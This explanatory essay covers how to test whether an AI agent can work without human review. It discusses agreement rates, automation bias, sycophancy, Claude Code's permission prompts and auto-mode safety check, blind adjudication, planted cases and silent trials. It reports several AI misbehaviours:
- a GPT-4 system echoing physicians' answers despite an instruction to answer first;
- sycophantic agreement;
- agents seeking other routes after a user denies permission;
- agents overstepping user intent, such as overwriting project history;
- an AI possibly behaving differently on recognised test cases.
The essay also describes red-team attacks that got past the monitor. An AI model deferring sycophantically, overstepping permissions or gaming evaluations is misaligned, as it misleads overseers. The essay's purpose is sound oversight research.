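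High blind agreement limits how much a particular operator can contribute. An operator who disagrees with the AI on 4% of cases can correct at most four errors per hundred cases, which may not justify the time spent reviewing every case. This is a reasonable argument for ending that operator's routine review, whether the AI is almost always right or shares most of its errors with the operator. But if the operator shares most of the AI's errors, a different reviewer could catch many that the operator misses.

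Suppose the AI and the operator each get 10 of every 100 refund requests wrong and share eight of those errors. They agree on 96 requests, and the operator can catch only two of the AI's ten mistakes. A reviewer who is wrong twice as often as the operator, but independently of the AI, would catch about eight. That reviewer would also wrongly object to about 18 of the AI's 90 correct decisions, so the company would need a way to settle the disagreements.

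## How seeing the other's answer changes agreement

In most of the comparisons so far, people and models answered separately. At work, one of them usually answers after seeing the other's answer. A physician may tell a chatbot what they suspect before asking for its opinion, and an operator who approves refunds sees the agent's proposal before deciding. The first answer can sway the second, which raises the agreement rate without necessarily making either more accurate.

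### When the AI sees the person's answer

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians diagnosed up to six written cases each with help from a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote down up to three possible diagnoses and three next steps, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which produced its own list of five diagnoses and seven next steps.

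*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint, describes an AI system that researchers had instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. But the person who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that it wasn't doing so. The researchers then took a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, and checked how often the AI's list contained everything on the physician's. For the group in which the AI went first, they compared its lists with answers it had never seen, from physicians in the other group.

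| | AI had not seen the physician's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| AI listed all the physician's diagnoses | 3% (1 of 29) | 48% (14 of 29) |
| AI listed all the physician's next steps | 24% (7 of 29) | 52% (15 of 29) |

The sample is small and the analysis was unplanned, but chance is a poor explanation for a difference between 1 and 14. Case difficulty can't explain it either, because the researchers matched the two samples by case. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might follow the instruction better.

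Despite the overlap, the AI's lists may have been just as good. With five places to fill, the AI could add a physician's ideas to its own, and some of those ideas were presumably good. But a physician who saw all three of their diagnoses on the list would probably take it as a second opinion that confirmed them, when the AI might have included them only because it had just read them.

The same thing can happen when a company replays old cases to see whether an AI would have matched the clerk. If the file still contains the clerk's note that a claim "looks fine", the AI can match the clerk by reading the note. The company has to remove such notes before the replay. Telling the AI to ignore them may not be enough, since a similar instruction failed in this trial.

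### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Everett and colleagues connect it to training on human approval, since people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

Sycophancy is hard to recognise in a single conversation. In one exchange from the trial, the AI had claimed that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the case description didn't mention one. The AI immediately conceded that the physician was correct, because the patient's temperature was 99.6 °F and a fever starts at 100.4 °F. Conceding was the right response, but a sycophantic model would have conceded just as readily if the temperature had been 102 °F. A test for sycophancy therefore needs cases where the user is known to be wrong.

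*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* comes close to such a test by using simulated patients. Six models answered 1,273 medical exam questions as ordinary questions, in conversation with a neutral patient, and in conversation with a patient who showed a cognitive bias. Each model's accuracy with the neutral patient was within six percentage points of its accuracy on the ordinary questions. All six models became markedly less accurate with the biased patient. Some of that loss may have come from a distorted account of the symptoms rather than from deference, though the harm to the patient is the same in either case.

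Sycophancy distorts an agreement rate most when the operator is wrong. A competent AI would have agreed with a correct operator anyway, so the matches that sycophancy adds come disproportionately from the operator's mistakes.

### When the person sees the AI's answer

People also tend to accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation.

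Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

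| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

These figures are averages over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians lost about twice as much on those cases, roughly 28 and 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

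However, the trial had no group without AI advice, so part of the difference may come from the second group not receiving helpful advice, rather than from wrong advice harming it. A physician who missed a diagnosis after reading a wrong suggestion counts towards the loss even if they would have missed it unaided.

An experiment on mammograms partly avoids this problem by comparing the same readers on right and wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

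| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated and nobody's health depended on the ratings, so the size of the effect may differ in a clinic. But companies often introduce an agent in a similar way to how Dratsch and colleagues introduced the suggestions. They start the agent on easy cases, and the operator watches it get them right. The operator's approval of harder cases then reflects the trust built on the easy ones.

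Operators' confidence may not show whether they were right to agree with an AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool, but their confidence didn't depend on whether its advice was right.

### How much people defer

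The effect isn't always this large. Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, on skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, reports that explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained wrong advice convincingly. But people, including physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

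*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics that checked whether physicians were copying an AI's text. The researchers compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in areas such as diagnosis and test ordering. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could miss the chatbot's influence on a few difficult cases.

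Some professionals give AI too little weight. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but seeing its output didn't improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect". An operator who gave an agent too little weight would reject many of its good proposals, so the approval rate would make the agent look worse than it is.

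A company can't correct an approval rate by subtracting a standard allowance for automation bias, because how much the AI's answer influences the operator depends on the operator, the task and the order of the answers. The company would have to measure that influence in its own work.

### What influence does to the arithmetic

Take yes-or-no decisions that an operator, working alone, gets wrong 10% of the time. An AI is also wrong on 10%, independently, so their blind agreement is 82%. Now let the operator see the AI's answer first, and go along with it in three-quarters of the cases where the two would have disagreed. If $a$ is the blind agreement rate and $w$ is the share of disagreements in which the operator gives way, the new agreement rate is

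$$a' = a + w(1 - a)$$

which comes to $0.82 + 0.75 \times 0.18 = 0.955$. The operator avoids as many mistakes by following the AI as they pick up from it, so both are still wrong on 10% of cases. Agreement has risen by 13.5 points and nobody has become more accurate.

Agreement rises even more for a worse AI. The table compares the first AI with one that is wrong on 30% of cases and whose errors are also independent of the operator's.

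| | AI wrong on 10% | AI wrong on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agreement | 82% | 66% |
| Agreement after the operator has seen the AI's answer | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| Operator's error rate alone | 10% | 10% |
| Operator's error rate after seeing the AI's answer | 10% | 25% |

The second AI would pass the 90% approval threshold that Baqar and colleagues propose for letting an agent act alone.

This also undermines the best argument for relying on agreement, which is that an AI's error rate can't exceed the operator's error rate plus their disagreement rate. A company that knew from an old audit that its operator was wrong on 10% of cases, and saw 8.5% disagreement with the second AI, would conclude that the AI was wrong on at most 18.5%, when the true figure is 30%. The bound holds only if the operator's error rate comes from the same decisions as the disagreement rate, and on those decisions seeing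 the AI's answers has raised the operator's error rate to 25%.

The formula works the same way when the AI follows the operator, but the trial then also overstates the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI that is wrong on 30% of cases sees the operator's answer first and adopts it in three-quarters of their disagreements. It would be wrong on only 15% of cases during the trial, because the operator is usually right when they disagree. Even an audit of the AI's answers against a reference standard would find only half the error rate it has when working alone. Once the company removes the operator, the AI has no answer to follow and is again wrong on 30% of cases.

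### Recording both answers first

Asking the operator to decide first prevents the AI from influencing the operator, but the operator's answer can still influence the AI, as the physicians' answers did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. For a blind comparison, the operator must record a decision before seeing the AI's, and the AI must work from a file that doesn't contain the operator's. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians keep answering first in everyday use, as they do in the audit, and that hospitals treat disagreement as a safety signal. They also advise reviewers not to try to maximise agreement.

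A company that measures both blind agreement and the approval rate on similar cases can calculate $w$ from the formula. If $w$ is high, most approvals that look like independent support for the AI are deference.

Seeing the AI's answer often helps, which is a good objection to hiding it. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 75% with conventional resources such as medical databases, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion, and 85% when it answered first. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16.

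A hospital could have good reasons to show physicians the AI's answer before they decide. It can still withhold the answer on a random sample of cases and measure agreement only on those. This takes some extra time. Physicians may also lose some of the AI's help on those cases, unless they see its answer after committing to their own and can then change their decision.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

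Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so one developer could face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A rule that approved everything would match users on 97% of ordinary prompts. That exceeds the 95% acceptance that the Cloud Security Alliance's framework requires before a Junior agent can be promoted, even though the rule would approve a command that deletes a database just as it would a routine test.

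The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve those. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which is better evidence of how carefully they review. Some of those rejections surely mean that the user wanted something different, not that the plan was dangerous, but they still show that users read plans and push back on them.

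One likely reason is that plans are easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how agents ask for approval and finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw one-line command, gives the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

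That paper also examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Some reports fell into both groups. The reports show that some harmful actions had the user's formal permission, but not how often approval fails, because they only cover cases where something went wrong.

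Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another route after a user denies permission. One objection could therefore lead to one rejection and then several approvals of other ways to do the same thing.

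The approval rate also leaves out actions that users no longer review. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Actions in those sessions didn't trigger prompts, so they count as neither approvals nor rejections.

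Fewer approval prompts don't always mean less supervision. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same pattern and adds that these users tended to step in when something seemed unusual. An approval rate doesn't count these interruptions, which reflect the users' judgement.

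### The tester experiment

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to find out whether users would notice a dangerous command. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the research vendor recorded the decision.

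Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode, an automated check in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
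|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check and the testers made the same decision in 247 cases (23%), and both were wrong in 110 of those, almost half. A rule that approved everything would have agreed with the testers 86% of the time, so Anthropic would have picked that rule over the check if it had chosen between them by agreement rate.

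The testers would have added little to the check because they approved nearly everything. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so blocking a command whenever either of them objected would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain would have been this small even though the testers' errors were close to independent of the check's (error consistency of about 0.02), which by the reasoning of the previous section should make them good partners.

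Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those early in a session to about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. IDC would treat a sustained fall in overrides as strong evidence of an agent's competence, but here overrides most likely fell because the testers had stopped reading.

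An approval under these conditions carries very little information, so even thousands of them wouldn't amount to a test of the agent. If one command in 100 is dangerous and users approve every safe one, 0.87% of the approved commands would still be dangerous at the testers' average blocking rate. After 50 prompts, the figure would be 0.95%, close to the original 1%.

### How far to trust the comparison

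Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws in the study to explain, but the study leaves several questions open.

Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100% despite being useless. According to the March account, Anthropic ran an earlier version of the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That rate is low enough for the check to be practical, if it holds for other users and for the newer version.

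The testers also had less at stake than a developer whose own project is at risk and knew the code less well, which could have made them less careful than real users. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. The fall in blocking over a session could also partly reflect which testers remained, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

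Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. Nobody has shown that the model's grades match a careful person's.

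Outside critics have focused on what the check misses. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of an earlier version, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests than Anthropic had reported, partly because the check did not review some file edits. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

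A user's approval can also mislead the automated check. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action, so a careless approval can weaken the check as well.

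Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving a risky action. The check did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching agents when it also received the explanations and the results of earlier actions. Human reviewers might also benefit from not seeing the explanations, at least for their first judgement.

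### When people should still review

Auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The company justified this extra autonomy by comparing how many dangerous commands the check blocked with how many the testers blocked, which is much better evidence than agreement. Users can still switch back to manual approval, and Claude Code does so itself after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

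But the experiment compared the check with people clicking through routine prompts. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

That advice is compatible with the testers' poor results if the person reviews only a few consequential actions and can see what each would do. Users who reject 39% of plans can evidently object. If the high-stakes change instead appears as one more line of code after 50 routine prompts, the tester experiment suggests about 19 in 20 people would approve it.

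## Checks that do not depend on the operator

Anthropic could count the dangerous commands its testers missed because it had chosen the commands and knew they were all dangerous. A company that watches an AI and an operator decide ordinary refund requests doesn't already know the right answers, so it has to get them from somewhere other than the operator. Experts can review the cases again and settle the answers, a process known as adjudication. The company can also insert test cases whose answers it knows, or wait to see how decisions turn out. These methods can reveal errors that the AI and the operator share, but only if the company also checks cases on which the two agree.

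### Why reviewing disagreements is not enough

Suppose an AI and an operator separately decide 1,000 yes-or-no requests. They agree on 950 and disagree on 50. To save money, the company asks an expert to review only the disagreements, and the expert sides with the AI on 30 and with the operator on 20. The company concludes that the AI made 20 mistakes and is 98% accurate.

But suppose that 50 of the 950 agreements are shared errors. The review misses all of them because the expert sees only the disagreements. The AI actually made 70 mistakes, so it is 93% accurate. Even a perfect expert would miss the shared errors, since they would review the same 50 disagreements.

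In medical testing this practice is called discrepant analysis. Researchers used it to evaluate new DNA tests for chlamydia against an imperfect established test, running a further test wherever the two disagreed. Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that this makes the new test look more accurate than it is, even if the further test is perfect. In a 1998 paper subtitled "when two wrongs don't make a right", the epidemiologist William Miller made a similar case.

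The FDA guidance on diagnostic tests illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong on seven of those 211. A reference standard is then applied to the nine disagreements and shows that the new test was right on eight. Some investigators would now correct the older test's results for those eight patients and leave the agreements unchanged. Agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the new test seems to miss one of 46 sick patients, when it actually misses seven of 51. This kind of revision can only raise agreement, because it turns some disagreements into agreements and never the reverse. The FDA notes that settling the disagreements by coin flip would also raise it.

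The nine disagreements are enough to establish that the new test made seven fewer errors than the older one, because errors made by both tests cancel out. But the totals, which were eight and 15 here, could have been one and eight with the same disagreements. A company that wants to know how often an AI will be wrong once nobody is checking therefore has to review agreements as well.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis, but some studies of AI still use something like it. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, researchers used CT scans to check 11 X-rays on which the AI had flagged a fracture that the radiologist's report didn't mention. They describe this check as exploratory. It could show whether the AI had found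 fractures the radiologist missed or had raised false alarms, but it could not reveal a fracture that both had missed.

### Blind adjudication

The remedy is to give the experts a random sample of agreements along with the disagreements. If the AI made $D$ errors among the disagreements, and the experts find $k$ errors in a sample of $m$ from the $A$ agreements, the AI's estimated error rate over all $N$ cases is

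$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\left(D + A \cdot \frac{k}{m}\right)$$

In the example, a sample of 190 agreements would contain about ten shared errors. The estimate is then $(20 + 950 \times 10/190)/1000$, or 7%, which is correct. It is not very precise, because ten errors in 190 cases is compatible with anywhere from about 27 to 90 shared errors in all 950. Still, the company has learned that the operator also makes most of the AI's mistakes, after reviewing 240 cases instead of 1,000.

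Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, sampled cases in this way at a virtual urgent care clinic. An AI interviewed patients by text and recommended a diagnosis and treatment, and a physician then saw each patient by video. The AI and the physician agreed on the diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals in 262 of 461 visits (56.8%). Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements. Each reviewed agreement counted about three times in the totals, to represent the agreements that were not reviewed.

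The reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful. If the clinic had used its physicians' decisions as the answer key, the AI would have scored only 56.8%.

The sampling was good, but the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, which makes the AI, paid for the study, and its employees did the adjudication. The treating physicians could also see the AI's recommendations, though they had to scroll down to find them. None of this shows that the ratings are wrong, but reviewers with a stake in the result should not know who made each recommendation.

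Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, hid the answers from reviewers better but had them check fewer agreements. Their AI judged from a retinal scan whether a patient with an eye disease needed another injection, and it matched the specialists' decisions in 357 of 429 examinations. Senior specialists regraded the 72 disagreements and 25 of the agreements without seeing the AI's answer or the original decision. They overturned the original decision in 12 disagreements and one agreement.

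If the 25 agreements were typical, the one shared error among them implies about 14 among all 357 agreements. That is more than the number of original decisions that the seniors overturned among the disagreements, and it would lower the AI's accuracy from the reported 85.5% to about 82.5%. The paper doesn't state how the researchers chose the 25, and a sample that small is compatible with anything from no further shared errors to about 70.

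Agreements need checking even when no human operator is involved. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined 1,507 tasks that test whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. They had a language model look for contradictions in each task's materials in two separate rounds. The rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107. Because the same model with the same instructions could make the same mistake twice, Ding and Wu also had 90 of the agreements reviewed blind, which changed two labels. In a simple random sample, two in 90 would imply about 31 wrong labels among the 1,400, with a plausible range from four to 109. These figures are rough because the sample was stratified, or drawn separately from different groups of tasks, but there could be as many wrong labels among the agreements as there were disagreements.

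### What blinding can and cannot do

An expert who knows the AI's answer can be swayed by it, just as an operator can. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, the expert reviewers knew the AI's conclusions when they set the reference standard. They identified four high-risk lesions that the AI had missed, so they weren't simply copying it, but the paper acknowledges that knowing the AI's output could have biased them.

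A company can test whether its blinding works. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists tried to tell whether an AI or a junior radiologist had prepared the diagnostic material they received on newborns' brain scans. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in the rest, so their guesses were little better than chance. Many AI agents write in a recognisable style, so a company may have to show experts only the agent's decision, without its explanation.

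Mixing agreements with disagreements also helps keep experts blind. An expert who receives only disagreements knows that somebody has probably made a mistake and may look harder than usual. If the company also wants experts to examine suspicious cases, it should keep those out of the estimate. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* calculated its main figures from 70 randomly chosen cases and reported 20 targeted ones separately.

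Blinding doesn't help if the experts lack the same information that the AI and the operator lacked. An accountant who looks only at the receipts from Toronto would probably read the dollar sign as US dollars too, and would confirm all of those agreements. The accountant needs the card statements to catch the mistake. The senior eye specialists had information the AI lacked, because they could consult earlier scans and medical records, while it saw only the current scan.

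Experts can also be wrong or disagree. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists and a panel of AI models separately looked for errors in solutions written by AI. The lead author then settled the differences without seeing which side had proposed which label. In 24 solutions, the final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, and the lead author decided the label for 16 of them. Masking the source prevented favouritism, but the reference standard for those solutions still depends heavily on one person's judgement.

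### Planted cases

A planted case is a test case with a known right answer that a company mixes in with real cases. Companies usually make one by altering a real case. For example, someone could move the purchase date on a valid refund request outside the 30-day limit, so that the right decision changes from approval to refusal. The company should include the original request too, because an AI that refused everything would get every altered request right.

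*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) applied this idea to AI systems that review scientific papers. In each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning, it tested the reviewers on 45 copies of papers with deliberately inserted errors and 15 clean copies. The altered copies showed which errors the reviewers caught, and the clean ones how often the reviewers raised false objections.

Even with the planted error known, someone had to decide whether a written review had identified it. The researchers gave that job to three AI models, which were unanimous on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts. When the panel was split or unsure, one of the three judged again with the whole reviewed paper available, and it confirmed the majority 92.3% of the time. The process is highly self-consistent, as the researchers say, but the confirming model was already on the panel, so its confirmation adds little evidence that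 the verdicts were correct. A company that tests an AI's refund decisions avoids this problem because it can check directly whether the AI paid the refund.

Planted cases can help distinguish imitation from other causes of shared error. The clerk who missed the memo about airport taxis still approves claims for them. The company could plant several such claims, dated after the rule changed, and make sure the AI has the current policy. An AI that approves them is probably following the clerk's example rather than the policy. Ordinary claims can't reveal this, because the clerk's habits and the policy usually lead to the same decision.

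The more kinds of mistake the company wants to rule out, the more cases it needs to plant. Suppose it plants ten cases of each of ten kinds, and the AI gets all 100 right. At 95% confidence, the AI's error rate on this mixture is below 3%, but its error rate on any one kind could be as high as 26%. If one kind would be much more harmful than the others, the company should plant more cases of that kind. These figures don't measure how often the AI will be wrong in ordinary work, which also depends on how common each kind of case is.

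Planted cases also tend to be too easy, because people plant the errors that come to mind, and a competent AI often avoids those already. For example, someone who overlooked that a dollar sign can mean Canadian dollars would not think to plant a receipt from Toronto. The FDA similarly warns that a study of only very healthy and very sick people makes a diagnostic test look better than it is, because it leaves out the intermediate cases that are hardest to diagnose.

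A company can build test cases from mistakes that AI systems have actually made, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* did, or reuse old cases that staff found difficult. Either way, it should check that the known answers are right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a person re-examine test items on which at least one of two AI judges appeared to have erred, along with a control sample that both judges had got right. The person was not shown the official answers. Their verdicts favoured GPT-6 Astra over the other judge by 1.7 percentage points more than the official answers did on one set of items, and by 3.3 points more on another.

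An AI might also recognise a planted case and treat it with unusual care. Invented customers may have no order history, or the altered date may contradict a delivery record elsewhere in the file. The company can check for such clues by asking a person, or another AI, to pick out the planted cases from a mixed batch. If they do much better than chance, the AI under test might also be able to spot the planted cases, and its results on them would be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

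### Outcomes and the option not taken

Events sometimes show whether a decision was right. If a company pays a refund and a bank later reports that the customer used a stolen card, the refund was a mistake, even if the AI and the operator both thought it was right. Outcomes like this can reveal mistakes that every expert would have made.

But the company usually sees only the outcome of the option the operator chose. If the operator refuses a refund, the company may never find out whether the customer was honest. This is called the selective labels problem. Outcomes are a less independent check than they seem, because the operator's own decisions determine which ones the company sees. When the AI would have granted a refund that the operator refused, there is often no outcome to compare.

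The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and are supposed to consider whether the defendant will return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear. They could check its predictions only for defendants whom judges had released, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. It is risky to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records don't contain.

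The researchers solved this by using the fact that some judges were more lenient than others with similar defendants. A refund office could do the same. Suppose a company randomly assigns refund requests to two operators. One pays 90 of every 100, of which nine turn out to be fraudulent. The other pays 80, of which six are fraudulent. The company has the AI refuse the ten riskiest of the 90 requests that the lenient operator paid, without showing it the outcomes. The company knows how all 80 remaining payments turned out. If only three are fraudulent, the AI has done better than the stricter operator while paying the same number of customers.

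Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could reduce what they counted as crime, mainly failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Judges had released about half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. Each of those releases would have lowered the algorithm's rate of agreement with the judges.

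The method works only if the lenient and strict operators receive similar cases, and it never tests the AI on requests that even the lenient operator refused. A judge may also jail someone for reasons unrelated to missed court dates, such as the risk of violence, and a comparison based on one outcome can miss them.

A more direct remedy is to override some refusals at random and see what happens. A shop could pay 2% of the small refund requests it would otherwise refuse, and accept the fraud losses as the cost of the information. This method is unsuitable where a wrong approval could do serious harm, as when a court releases a defendant or a company runs a dangerous command.

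Even a visible outcome can mislead. The benchmark that Ding and Wu examined counts an agent as successful if its input crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. In one run, an AI passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks. Ding and Wu concluded that 89 of those passes had triggered a different defect from the intended one, and that ten more lacked enough evidence to tell. Excluding both groups lowered the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%, though they caution that these verdicts came partly from a language model and still need independent validation. Similarly, 24 of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* contained an error in the reasoning. An agent that gets one task right by faulty reasoning may get the next one wrong.

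### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI receives real cases as they arrive and records what it would do, but nobody sees or acts on its decisions. The operator handles the cases as before. This prevents the AI from influencing the operator and tests it on current cases in the format it will have to handle.

Testing a model on old data can be a poor substitute for a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions about new patients without affecting their treatment. In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues reported a silent trial of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. The model had scored 0.90 on the original data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, but it scored 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers traced the failure to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected, and in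 the format of the images. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

However, a silent trial only provides the AI's answers. If the company compares them with the operator's decisions, it measures only blind agreement, and it still needs experts or outcomes to determine who was right.

A silent trial also can't show what happens when people use the system. Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals repeat their paired-error audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers. Offline, the audit can only measure how many of the clinicians' errors the model could catch, but clinicians may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

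### What changes when review ends

The results of any trial may stop applying once the operator no longer reviews each case, partly because other people adapt. Suppose 5% of refund requests are fraudulent and the AI would miss a fifth of those, wrongly paying 1% of all requests. Fraudsters learn nothing from a silent trial, because the AI doesn't pay anyone. Once it does, they can discover which stories work and repeat them. If fraud doubles to 10% of requests and the AI now misses half of it, wrong payments rise to 5% of all requests, even though the AI hasn't changed.

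Another reason is that operators do work that the trial doesn't record. An operator may correct a mistyped order number or phone a customer before making a decision, which gives the AI a better file to work from than it will have once the operator leaves.

When an agent takes several steps, a silent trial tests its first decision much better than its later ones. For example, the agent might decide to ask a customer for a photograph, while the operator pays without one. The customer never receives the agent's request, so nobody learns what the agent would have done with the reply.

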